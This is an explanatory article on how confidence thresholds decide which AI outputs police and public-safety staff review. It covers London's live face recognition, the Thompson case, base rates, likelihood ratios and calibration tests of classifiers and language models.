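# Confidence thresholds for human review of AI decisions in policing and public safety

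## How a score decides what a person reviews

A confidence threshold is a cut-off on the confidence score, a number that an AI system attaches to its output to show how sure it is, for example, that two photographs show the same person or that an object on camera is a gun. Police forces and other public-safety agencies run these systems at volumes that no staff could check by hand, so the threshold determines which outputs a person reviews. In live face recognition, a well-documented example, street cameras capture the faces of people walking past, and software compares them with a watchlist of photographs of people the police want to find.

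On 23 February 2024, the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, on his way home while it was using live face recognition near London Bridge station. He later challenged the force's policy in the High Court. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the two judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), described what happens to a face in such a deployment. They worked from a policy that the force adopted some months after the stop, but they found the process materially the same as one in South Wales that the courts had examined years earlier.

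1. Before the cameras go live, officers load the watchlist. The software measures each face on it and stores the measurements as a set of numbers, a biometric template.
2. A camera picks up a passer-by, and the software makes a template of that face too.
3. The software compares the new template with those on the watchlist and produces a similarity score, which is a number for how alike two faces are by the software's own measure and not a probability that they belong to one person.
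4. If the score exceeds a pre-set number, the software sends an alert. If it does not, the software deletes the passer-by's template at once and blurs the face on the officers' screens.
5. After an alert, specially trained officers look at the two images, judge whether the match is viable and decide what to do about it.

Thompson's face scored above the threshold against a photograph of his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. Thompson wrote in The Independent (2025) of a nudge on the shoulder, a hand on the elbow and a group of six or seven officers. According to the judgment, the officers doubted that he was the man on the watchlist. They still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

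The pre-set number in step 4 is public for more recent deployments. The Metropolitan Police's running record, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists a minimum setting of 0.64 for every deployment up to mid-October. This setting determines only whether an officer sees the match, and the software does not stop anyone at any step.

### Two arrangements with one name

In general guidance on AI, a "confidence threshold" usually works in almost the opposite way. *Confidence Thresholding*, a guide from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, describes three tiers. Predictions with confidence above about 95% proceed automatically, those between 70% and 95% may trigger further validation or human review, and those below 70% get extensive oversight or make the system fall back on a cautious default. These percentages are examples, and they vary with the use.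 In the guide, a self-driving car changes lane without further checks only above 98%, while a bank's fraud system lets a payment through above 90%.

In the Turing Institute's scheme people look at the low scores. In the London scheme they look at the high ones. The difference matters enough to need two names:

- A review threshold is the score below which an output goes to a person and above which the system's decision stands.
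- An alert threshold is the score below which the system discards an output and above which a person sees it.

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), every answer from an AI agent gets a score. The workflow acts without review on answers that score at or above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. With the threshold at 0.53, the best of the tested methods automated 62% of the workload, and 95% of those automated answers were correct. The 62% is the coverage, the share of cases that the system decides without passing them to a person. The 5% of automated answers that were wrong is the selective error, the error rate among those cases. Accuracy can be 95% with a threshold of 0.53 because it is an average over all the automated answers, including some that scored far higher. Data protection guidance from ADGM, the financial free zone in Abu Dhabi,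 applies the idea less strictly. In ADGM's *Data Subject Rights*, a relatively low score is a signal that the human reviewer should have more input in the final decision.

Official documents on police face recognition consistently describe an alert threshold. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, defines it in *Terminology* (2022) as the adjustable point at which a comparison of two images produces an alert, and calls the human assessment that follows "adjudication". The College's *Live facial recognition* adds that this assessment keeps identification from resting on an algorithm alone. British Transport Police (2026), the force for the railways, promises in its policy that a human will always decide whether to engage with a possible match. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, says the systems disregard scores below the threshold.

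When police compare a photograph against a stored database after an event, the search has two settings. NPL (2025), the UK's measurement institute, describes these as a face-match threshold and a cap on how many top matches the search returns. A trained user at the Metropolitan Police receives the candidates in ranked order with their scores and judges whether any is viable. The face-match threshold is still an alert threshold, but the cap can also exclude candidates. If the search returns only ten matches, the user doesn't see the person ranked eleventh, however high the score.

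A system can also have both an alert threshold and a review threshold. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) gives the example of software that decides whether two records refer to the same entity. The software accepts confident matches, rejects clear non-matches, and sends uncertain cases to a person. Its lower threshold serves as the alert threshold and its upper one as the review threshold. Officially, police face recognition has only the lower threshold, so no match can stand without an officer looking at it, however high its similarity score.

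When a review threshold sends only low-confidence decisions to a person, nobody checks the mistakes a system makes with high confidence. The Turing Institute warns that high-confidence predictions may still be wrong, particularly when the input is unlike the model's training data or was designed to deceive the model. An agency will learn of these errors only if it reviews a sample of the decisions above the threshold or if someone affected complains.

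When software alerts only above a threshold score, nobody sees the people on the watchlist it misses. On 21 August 2026 the Metropolitan Police scanned an estimated 2,953 faces in Curtain Road, Shoreditch, against a watchlist of 18,231 people and got no alerts. Perhaps no one on the list walked by, or perhaps several did but scored too low, at 0.60 for example. The force records true alerts, false alerts, arrests and faces seen, but not people missed. It could hardly count them, because the software has already deleted the templates that scored below the threshold. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) gives the only way to measure misses, which is to put police officers or staff on a special watchlist, send them through the crowd, and count how many trigger an alert.

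### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

A false positive occurs when the software detects something that is not there, as when it matched Thompson to his brother. A false negative occurs when it misses something that is there, as when a wanted person walks past without an alert. The base rate is the share of examined cases in which the thing sought is present, here the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist.

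In the College of Policing's example, the system finds nine of every ten watchlist members who pass, and one in every 1,000 passers-by triggers a false alert. Suppose 10,000 people walk past the camera and ten of them are on the list.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 9 true positives | 1 false negative | 10 |
| Not on the watchlist | 10 false positives | 9,980 true negatives | 9,990 |
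| Total | 19 | 9,981 | 10,000 |

The top row gives the true positive identification rate (TPIR), the share of searches for a person who is in the database that return that person: 9 out of 10, or 90%. The second row gives the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for a person who is not in the database that still return someone: 10 out of 9,990, or 0.1%. (The College divides by everyone who passes, which makes no practical difference when so few of them are on the list.)

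In the table, 10 of the 19 alerts point to the wrong person despite an error rate of only 0.1%, because the base rate is low: just ten people in the crowd are on the watchlist. If 100 were, the same system would produce about 90 true alerts and 10 false ones, so nine alerts in ten would be right. If only one were, fewer than one alert in ten would be right. Judging how far to trust an alert therefore requires both the error rates and the base rate.

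London's real figures are much better than the College's illustration. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 Metropolitan Police alerts in 2024–25 were true, with a false positive rate of 0.0003%, more than 300 times lower than in the illustration. But a low false positive rate is no evidence that a search finds anyone. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000. The scans produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

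A true alert means that the software matched the right person, but it does not always lead to an arrest. In Brixton on 14 May 2026, the Metropolitan Police had 25 alerts and recorded all of them as confirmed and true; 15 led to arrests, two to some other outcome and eight to no action. *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (The Star, 2026) reports first-hand that officers in Victoria responded to an alert by briefly questioning a man and letting him go. Police said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions on him, not a warrant.

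Raising the alert threshold moves people in both rows of the table from "alert" to "no alert", so there are fewer false positives and more false negatives. Lowering it does the opposite, and the College warns forces not to chase the highest possible detection rate, because the false alerts may become too many to manage. In Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*, Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson, who study technology and public administration at the University of Virginia, compare the threshold to a control knob. Raising a review threshold instead sends more cases to people, which lowers the coverage but normally leaves fewer errors among the cases that no one checks.

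### The argument for a review threshold

Review thresholds are attractive because reviewers' time is scarce. If most outputs are right and the scores identify the doubtful ones, an agency can assign reviewers to those and accept the rest without review. This approach is sound for policing decisions only if six conditions hold.

1. Lower scores mark likelier errors. If mistakes were spread evenly across the scores, reading the low-scoring outputs would catch no more of them than reading a random sample of the same size.

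2. The number matches the real error rate in the field, for every group of people. This is calibration: of outputs that score 0.9, about 90% are right. A score can rank cases well and still be badly off as a statement of how many are wrong, and an overall average can conceal one group with far more errors than another.

3. The agency can state what an error costs and what a review costs. Without both there is no reason to put the line at 95% and not at 80%. Lungu and Johnson point out that medicine makes this kind of trade-off openly: tests for infectious disease often accept extra false positives so as not to miss a contagious patient. In policing the costs fall on different people. A false positive may put an innocent person in handcuffs, while a false negative may leave a real danger undetected.

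4. Reviewers do better than the system on the cases they get. These will be the hard ones, where the image is poor or the evidence ambiguous, so being good on average is not enough. *READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in companies, makes the related point that the share of cases a system hands over cannot show whether a deployment is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to those cases afterwards. The human's errors belong in the total as well.

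5. The law allows lighter review, or none, above the line.

6. Someone accountable sets the line and rechecks it. The Turing Institute notes that a fixed threshold can go stale as a model's performance declines or the incoming data change. Lungu and Johnson add that vendors or agencies often set these lines quietly, out of public view.

An agency does not need to meet all six conditions for every use of a score. If the only condition met is that lower scores mean errors are more likely, the agency can still use the scores to order a queue, so that a person reviews every output but starts with the most doubtful. To set a threshold, the agency needs to know the real error rates and the consequences of setting it higher or lower. To let decisions that score above the threshold stand without review, it also needs legal permission and someone accountable for the results.

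An alert threshold doesn't need the legal permission, because a person checks every case above it. It still depends on good reviewers. Under a review threshold, reviewers check cases where the system is unsure, whereas officers who receive face-recognition alerts see only the system's strongest matches and have to notice the occasional wrong one. In the Metropolitan Police figures for 2024–25, about one in every 200 alerts was wrong.

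## What the score means in different kinds of system

The meaning of the Metropolitan Police's 0.64 threshold depends on how the model computes its scores. It is not a percentage, though it looks like one. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) sorts AI tools by the job they do, such as surveillance or case management, which helps with deciding how much oversight a tool needs. For thresholds, sorting by type of model is more useful, because two tools with the same job can produce numbers with different meanings.

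### Face matching

Face recognition software scores a pair of faces by comparing their templates. According to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), it generally treats each template as a point in a space with many dimensions. It may measure the straight-line distance between the points, the "Manhattan" distance (the sum of the differences along each dimension) or the angle between them. Vendors then present the result so that a higher number means the faces are more alike.

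Suppose a template had only two numbers, and two photographs gave (3, 4) and (4, 3). The straight-line distance between them is √2, or about 1.41, and the Manhattan distance is 2. The cosine of the angle between them, a common measure of similarity, is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. All three numbers describe the same pair correctly, but none is the probability that the photographs show the same person.

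A low score doesn't mean that two photographs are of different people, either. An out-of-focus photograph can score low against a sharp one of the same person, just as sharp photographs of two different people do.

### Image and sound classifiers

A classifier sorts an input into categories it learned in training. Its last layer produces a raw score for each category, which can be any positive or negative number, and a formula squeezes the raw scores into the range from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no question the usual formula is the sigmoid, where z is the raw score:

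p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a raw score of 2 becomes 0.88. With several categories, the usual formula is the softmax:

p(i) = e^(z(i)) / [e^(z(1)) + e^(z(2)) + … + e^(z(K))]

If a sound classifier gives raw scores of 3 for gunshot, 1 for firework and 0 for a car backfiring, the softmax formula turns them into 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. These look like probabilities because the formula always produces numbers that add up to 1, apart from rounding. Only testing can show whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that 84% of sounds scored 0.84 for gunshot are gunshots. The formula also has no option for "none of these", so it still divides the total among the same three categories when the sound is a slammed door, and the gunshot score may be high.

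Camera systems add a further step, because a detector may draw several boxes on one image, each with its own confidence, while an alarm needs one number. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, compared three ways to get it. One takes the most confident box. Another, the noisy-OR, lets weak boxes add up:

score = 1 − (1 − c1)(1 − c2)(1 − c3)

where c1 to c3 are the confidences of the top three boxes. The remaining rule takes the most confident box but ignores any that covers less than 0.1% of the image. If three large boxes each have a confidence of 0.4, the most-confident-box rule gives 0.4 and the noisy-OR gives 0.78, so with a threshold of 0.5 only the noisy-OR raises an alarm. An agency that knows the threshold but not the rule doesn't know much. With thresholds set to miss 5% of fire and smoke images, the noisy-OR produced the fewest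 false alarms. Ignoring small boxes produced the most, since some real fires were small and far away.

### Number-plate readers

A plate reader typically uses a softmax to choose the character at each position, so it produces seven confidences for a seven-character plate. If each confidence is 0.95, the confidences are calibrated and errors are independent, the chance that the whole plate is right is 0.95^7, or about 70%, even though the average confidence is 0.95. One wrong character can match the plate to somebody else's car.

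*HAT Super-Resolution and a PARSeq+CLIP4STR Voting Ensemble* (Krishnan and Krishnan, 2026) describes a number-plate reader for a competition on French plates as narrow as 12 pixels. A correct character earned two points, a wrong one lost one point, and a blank scored zero. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is positive only if p is above one third. The reader leaves a character blank when its confidence is below 0.33. This threshold follows from the scoring rules, but it is the right one only if characters read with a confidence of 0.33 are correct one time in three.

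Other plate readers use confidence scores differently. *BLPR* (2026) describes a reader that passes a plate to a second model if it finds fewer than six characters, or if any character's confidence is less than 15% of the highest on that plate. The confidence test is relative, so it doesn't catch a plate on which every character is equally doubtful. The reader in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) keeps a reading only if its confidence is above 0.4 and the text fits the Romanian plate format. Once it has at least three readings of a vehicle, it takes a vote weighted by confidence. The vote removes errors that occur in a few frames, but presumably not an error that mud on the plate causes in every frame.

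All these confidences concern the characters. They carry no information about whether the police database entry for that plate is up to date.

### Risk assessment tools

Many risk tools use much simpler models. US courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when they decide whether to release someone before trial. The PSA uses nine factors to score three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, *How the PSA Works*). The violence score, for example, counts a pending charge and any earlier violent conviction.

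The points come from logistic regression, which models the odds of an outcome:

log(odds) = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + …

Each x is a factor and each b is that factor's weight. A factor that is present multiplies the odds by e^b, its odds ratio, so a weight of 0.69 doubles them. Stanford Law School (2019) quotes one of the PSA's researchers as saying the points reflect these odds ratios. The PSA adds up the points and converts the totals into scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear and for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence.

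A regression can directly give the probability that someone will miss court, but converting that probability to a scale hides it. To learn what a score of 4 means, someone has to check what share of the people who scored 4 later missed court. A 4 doesn't mean a 40% chance, and it isn't necessarily twice the risk of a 2.

A risk score also differs from the other numbers here because it is the prediction itself, not the system's confidence in a prediction. A score of 50% may rest on excellent evidence that half the people in a certain group reoffend. Sending everyone with a low risk score to a reviewer would therefore select people by risk, not by how doubtful the assessment is.

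### Language models

Language models provide at least three kinds of confidence score. The most direct comes from the probabilities of tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model writes one at a time. A softmax gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This measures how likely the wording was, so "the man ran off" and "the suspect fled" split the probability even when they report the same fact. Long answers also score low because they are long. Token probabilities are easier to use when the answer is short and comes from a fixed set, such as the categories for an emergency call.

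Another method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often its answers agree. If eight answers in ten match, the score is 0.8. This takes ten runs instead of one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 1.0.

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to have the model state one in words or as a number. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from each of three openly available models in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers clustered at a few high values. With scores like these, moving a threshold within the lower half of the scale barely changes which decisions go to human review.

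### What a threshold can do with each kind of output

Some systems report only a yes or a no. *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (2026) tested a classifier on 138 gunshots and 140 other sounds. The classifier labelled 130 of the 278 sounds as gunshots, and 17 of those were something else. An officer who receives only the word "gunshot" can't tell which alerts are doubtful. The agency can set its own threshold only if the vendor supplies the score behind the answer.

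A ranked list shows which candidates are most similar to the search image, but even the top candidate may be a poor match. The National Academies note that face searches in criminal investigations usually run without a threshold and always return the most similar photographs, so a search for someone who isn't in the database still produces candidates. A threshold would let such a search return no candidates, but it would also lose some real leads. In one test, algorithms searched 12 million police photographs for the person in a heavily blurred picture. Nearly all failed, but one ranked the right person 16th. Any threshold low enough to include that person would also have included the 15 wrong people who scored higher.

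When a system sorts its results into categories, an agency can set a different threshold for each one, and often should. Sandireddy set a single threshold intended to miss no more than 5% of images with fire, smoke or both. The threshold met that target overall but missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke, which is often the first sign of a fire.

Risk bands come from thresholds that someone has already set. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues describe VioGén, the system Spanish police use to assess the danger to women from violent partners or former partners. Under a 2019 instruction it had five levels, each with a standard set of protective measures. Police had to reassess a low-risk case within 60 days and a high-risk case within seven. In a system like this, a difference in points changes the protection a woman gets only if it crosses a boundary between bands,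 and near a boundary one point can be enough. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* describes a Basque police tool that asks 20 questions worth up to 48 points. An agency can move a boundary later only if it keeps the points and not just the band.

Confidence thresholds are hardest to apply to free text. Some US police departments use AI to draft reports, often from body-camera recordings, and these reports have no single score to compare with a threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes a test at Carnegie Mellon University with an assault case. The input recorded that the victim was not taken to a medical facility and gave no reason, but the draft said the victim had refused to go. One wrong verb would barely change the average confidence for a whole report. If a report makes 40 statements, each with an independent 99% chance of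 being right, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one is wrong. If each statement had its own score, a threshold could highlight individual statements for an officer to check against the recording, but it couldn't show that the report as a whole is safe to sign.

Some cases get no useful score, whatever type of output the system gives. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) reports that a commercial system at its default setting detected no face in 22% of the test images, mostly small faces from simulated security cameras. An agency needs a separate rule for such cases because changing the threshold won't recover them.

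| Type of model | Output | What the number means | What a threshold needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face matching | Alert or ranked list | Closeness of two templates on the vendor's scale | Error rates at each setting, for this version, image quality and database size |
| Image or sound classifier | Category, or yes or no | The category's share after a softmax, or a sigmoid value | A test on labelled local recordings, and the rule for combining detections |
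| Number-plate reader | Characters | Confidence at each position | A rule for combining positions, and the error rate for whole plates |
| Risk assessment tool | Points or a band | Risk relative to other people assessed | The observed rate of the outcome in each band |
| Language model, short answer | Category or brief text | Likelihood of the wording, stated confidence or agreement | A checked sample of answers to the same task |
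| Language model, long text | Free text | No single number | A separate score for each statement that someone can check |

### From a similarity score to a probability

Turning a similarity score into the chance that two images show the same person takes two steps. The first produces a likelihood ratio, which Ali, in *Biometric Score Calibration for Forensic Face Recognition*, writes in essentially this form:

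LR = P(score | same person) / P(score | different people)

A likelihood ratio (LR) of 1,000 means that the score is 1,000 times as probable if the images show the same person as if they show two different people. To calculate it, an analyst needs many pairs of photographs known to show the same person and many known to show different people, all taken in conditions like those of the case. Geradts used logistic regression, which in its simplest form gives log(LR) = a + b × score, with a and b fitted to the known pairs. He also capped the results, because extending the curve beyond the data can produce enormous ratios that the data don't support.

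The second step brings in the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looks at the score:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* points out that the likelihood ratio does not vary with prevalence, so prevalence has to be accounted for in the prior.

Suppose a photograph could show any one of a million people, all equally likely, and the software's score for one of them has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. The prior odds that the photograph shows that person are 1 to 999,999. Multiplying by 10,000 gives odds of about 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1%. If the right person is certain to score this high, one in 10,000 of the others will too, which is about 100 people.

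The same score means much more if other evidence has narrowed the field. If the person must be one of 100 people who were in a building, the prior odds are 1 to 99. A likelihood ratio of 10,000 raises those odds to about 101 to 1, which is a 99% probability that the match is correct. The prior comes from the rest of the investigation, not the software, so even an accurate likelihood ratio of 10,000 doesn't mean a one-in-10,000 chance of error.

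The ratio also depends on who the "different people" are. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) describes the top of the fraction as similarity and the bottom as typicality, or how common such features are among the other possible sources. A similarity score alone doesn't distinguish a close match on a rare face from a close match on a common one. Relatives are an extreme example. When the software matched Shaun Thompson to his brother, a ratio based on comparisons between strangers would have badly overstated the evidence. In Geradts's tests, mostly on synthetic faces, using the same conversion from score to ratio for everyone made the ratio too high for some ethnic groups and too low for others, with about a fivefold gap between the extremes.

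Forensic examiners are moving from simply declaring a match towards reporting likelihood ratios, according to the *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*. Police can set an alert threshold without converting scores to likelihood ratios, by counting the true and false alerts at each setting. They need the conversion to say how strong one particular match is as evidence.

### Why scores from different algorithms cannot be compared

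No standard governs similarity scores. The National Academies list vendors' scales that run from 0 to 1, 0 to 100, 0 to 19,000 and 2 to 3. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined Cognitec's software at thresholds between 0.70 and 0.90. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same test images, and the thresholds that worked best for Idemia's software were between 3,052 and 3,981.

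Scores from different algorithms wouldn't be comparable even if they all ran from 0 to 1, because algorithms distribute their scores differently. Some spread them smoothly, while others put nearly all of them close to 0 or 1. The two fire detectors that Sandireddy tested both gave confidences from 0 to 1. When each image was judged by its most confident box, with a threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%.

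Scores from a new version of an algorithm may not be comparable with scores from the old one. Retraining changes the network that makes the templates, so the same two photographs can get a different score even if the product's name and scale stay the same. An agency that keeps its old threshold may therefore get more false alerts or more misses. A more accurate version can also bring new problems. In Geradts's tests, the recogniser that did best on still images had the largest differences between ethnic groups on video, and he concludes that each new version needs its own validation for each group.

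Even when the software version stays the same, a score's meaning can change with how the software is used. Poorer images change the scores of both true and false matches. Searching a bigger database is more likely to produce a false match. If each comparison with a stranger has a one-in-100-million chance of a false match, a search of an 18,231-person watchlist produces one about 0.02% of the time, and a search of 12 million photographs about 11% of the time. Keeping false matches equally rare in a bigger database requires a higher threshold, though usually only slightly higher.

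To compare two algorithms fairly, an analyst has to compare their errors rather than their scores. The usual method is to set each algorithm's threshold so that both have the same false positive rate, say one in 10,000, on the same images, and then see which misses fewer people.

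## Whether confidence scores match real error rates

Even a fair comparison of two algorithms doesn't show whether their confidence scores match their real error rates. To set a review threshold, an agency needs scores that match the real error rate and rank wrong answers below right ones, and a system can do one without the other.

### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Suppose a system gives each answer a confidence score C between 0 and 1. Its accuracy is simply the share of answers that are right. It is calibrated if, for every value c,

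P(answer is right | C = c) = c

Brom and Weigang (2026) point out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that a match between confidence scores and real error rates holds across groups of answers and guarantees nothing about any single answer.

Ranking concerns only the order of the scores. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer outscores every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

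Wang and colleagues give an extreme case of calibration without ranking. A system that is right 82% of the time and scores every answer 0.82 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its right answers. In the opposite case, a system scores all its right answers 0.3 and all its wrong ones 0.2. These scores are poor estimates of the probability that an answer is right, yet a threshold of 0.25 would send all the errors, and only the errors, to a reviewer. Finding that threshold would first require checking a sample of answers.

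### Measuring the gap

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts outputs into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share that is right, and averages the gaps, giving bigger bins more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |share right − average score|

If a bin of 1,000 alerts has an average score of 0.95 and 820 of them are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 13 percentage points. An agency that trusted the scores would expect about 50 wrong alerts but get 180.

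If the same system also produced 4,000 outputs with an average score of 0.60, and 2,480 of them (62%) were right, the ECE would be (0.2 × 0.13) + (0.8 × 0.02) = 0.042. The scores would be off by about four percentage points on average, but those above a review threshold of, say, 0.9 would be off by 13. The ECE also changes with the number of bins, and it tends to be too high when each bin holds few outputs.

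The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. An alert scored 0.95 adds 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. If all 1,000 alerts in the example scored exactly 0.95, their Brier score would be 0.1645. Scoring them all 0.82 would lower it to 0.1476. The difference, 0.0169, is the square of the 13-point gap (0.13²).

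If all those alerts get the same score, 0.82 gives the lowest Brier score. Statisticians call a measure that rewards probabilities for matching the real rate in this way a proper scoring rule. But the Brier score would fall further if the system could give the 180 wrong alerts lower scores than the 820 right ones. It therefore reflects both calibration and ranking, and a tester also needs the AUROC or the bins to tell which is at fault.

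### Repairing the scores

Interest in calibration grew after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small image classifier designed in 1998 with a much deeper one from 2016. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate but badly overconfident. The paper's remedy, temperature scaling, is still the standard one. It divides the raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax turns them into probabilities.

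Dividing by T = 2 turns the raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 for gunshot, firework and backfiring car into 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The softmax then gives 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 instead of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A temperature above 1 makes a model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. To choose T, an analyst takes labelled examples that the model was not trained on and finds the value that gives the right answers the highest probability overall.

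Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling. It replaces each score with the share of right answers observed around that score, but never lets the value fall as the score rises. Suppose five equally large bands of scores, from lowest to highest, turn out to be right 60%, 75%, 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 72.5%. Because it fits many values instead of one, it needs more labelled examples, and with too few it will fit random variation in the sample.

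Neither method gives the model any new information about which answers are wrong. Temperature scaling also applies the same correction to every case, which can leave large errors in some kinds of case. Brom and Weigang used it on Laya, an openly available model that picks from a list of answers. On requests in Portuguese it cut the ECE from 0.110 to 0.045, but the ECE for requests about dates and times was still 0.312. Rounding can make this correction impossible. A competing model, Jev, rounds its probabilities to two decimals and gives about three quarters of its answers a probability of exactly 1.00, so no temperature can distinguish between those answers.

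### Language models' stated confidence

The quality of stated confidence varies widely between language models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for an answer and a probability. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, recall of particular words in well-known texts, and facts that no model could know. With four options, guessing at random and stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse.

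The two best-calibrated models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%. It was among the newest models in the test. Developers have since replaced most of these models, but a newer release doesn't guarantee better calibration.

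A model's calibration also depends on the task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models a quiz of 34 questions about charts, each in three versions. The gaps ran in both directions:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% | +13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% | +0.8 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% | −1.5 |
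| Grok 4.6 | 88.7% | 94.1% | −5.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% | −6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% | −7.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated here. Sánchez then had it answer 41 questions by finding and combining facts from a folder of invented financial documents, which is closer to what an investigator might ask. It was right 82.9% of the time when the folder held only relevant documents and 78.9% when it also held irrelevant ones. Sánchez reports that the model's stated confidence in this task was the same whether its answer was right or wrong, which would make it useless for choosing which answers to review. The test is small, and some of its results depend on how strictly the answers are marked.

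Calibration at the top of the confidence scale matters most for a review threshold, and an average can hide errors there. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured models' confidence on tasks that involved filling gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same overall calibration error, at 0.12, 0.12 and 0.13. At the highest confidence level, though, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. An agency that accepted only top-confidence answers would have been safe with GPT-5.2 and much less so with Gemini 3.1. Several other models had errors above 0.4.

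### Guessing instead of abstaining

A model that doesn't know something can decline to answer, which protects the user even if nobody sets a threshold. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a revised version. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all the responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. If a model gets 70 questions out of 100 right and has a rate of 50%, it answers 15 wrongly and declines or only partly answers the other 15.

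The rates differ widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% in September for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* listed 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. That rise is hard to interpret because the firm had removed the easiest questions in October.

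Models that know more don't necessarily guess less. Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, at 79%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate. A low hallucination rate also doesn't show whether a model's confidence scores are calibrated. When a model abstains, it is in effect applying a review threshold that its developer set, and an agency that buys the model may not know what that threshold is.

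### Decision models under noise and in other languages

Jev and Laya belong to a new class of decision models that take a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and return a probability for each answer without generating text. A public-safety agency might use one to sort messages from the public. Brom and Weigang tested them on 2,000 short requests to a voice assistant, each with five possible meanings. In clean English, Jev was right 96.2% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of just 0.019 and an AUROC of 0.89. Of the 780 answers it gave a probability of 1.00, 776 were right.

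These scores are good, but thresholds based on them often failed on messages with ordinary typing errors. Brom and Weigang chose thresholds on clean text so that at least 95% of the answers scoring above them would be right, and repeated this with 1,000 different samples. They then applied the thresholds to messages with typos in one word in ten, swapped words and missing punctuation. Jev's accuracy in English fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%, but 75% of the thresholds missed the 95% target. With a version of Laya that they had trained on similar requests, 97% missed it.

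Deliberate errors do more damage. The researchers searched for the single typo that would most reduce the trained Laya's confidence in its original answer, and one typo changed the decision in 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests. Among the decisions that changed after one or more typos, the median confidence before the typos was 0.9999.

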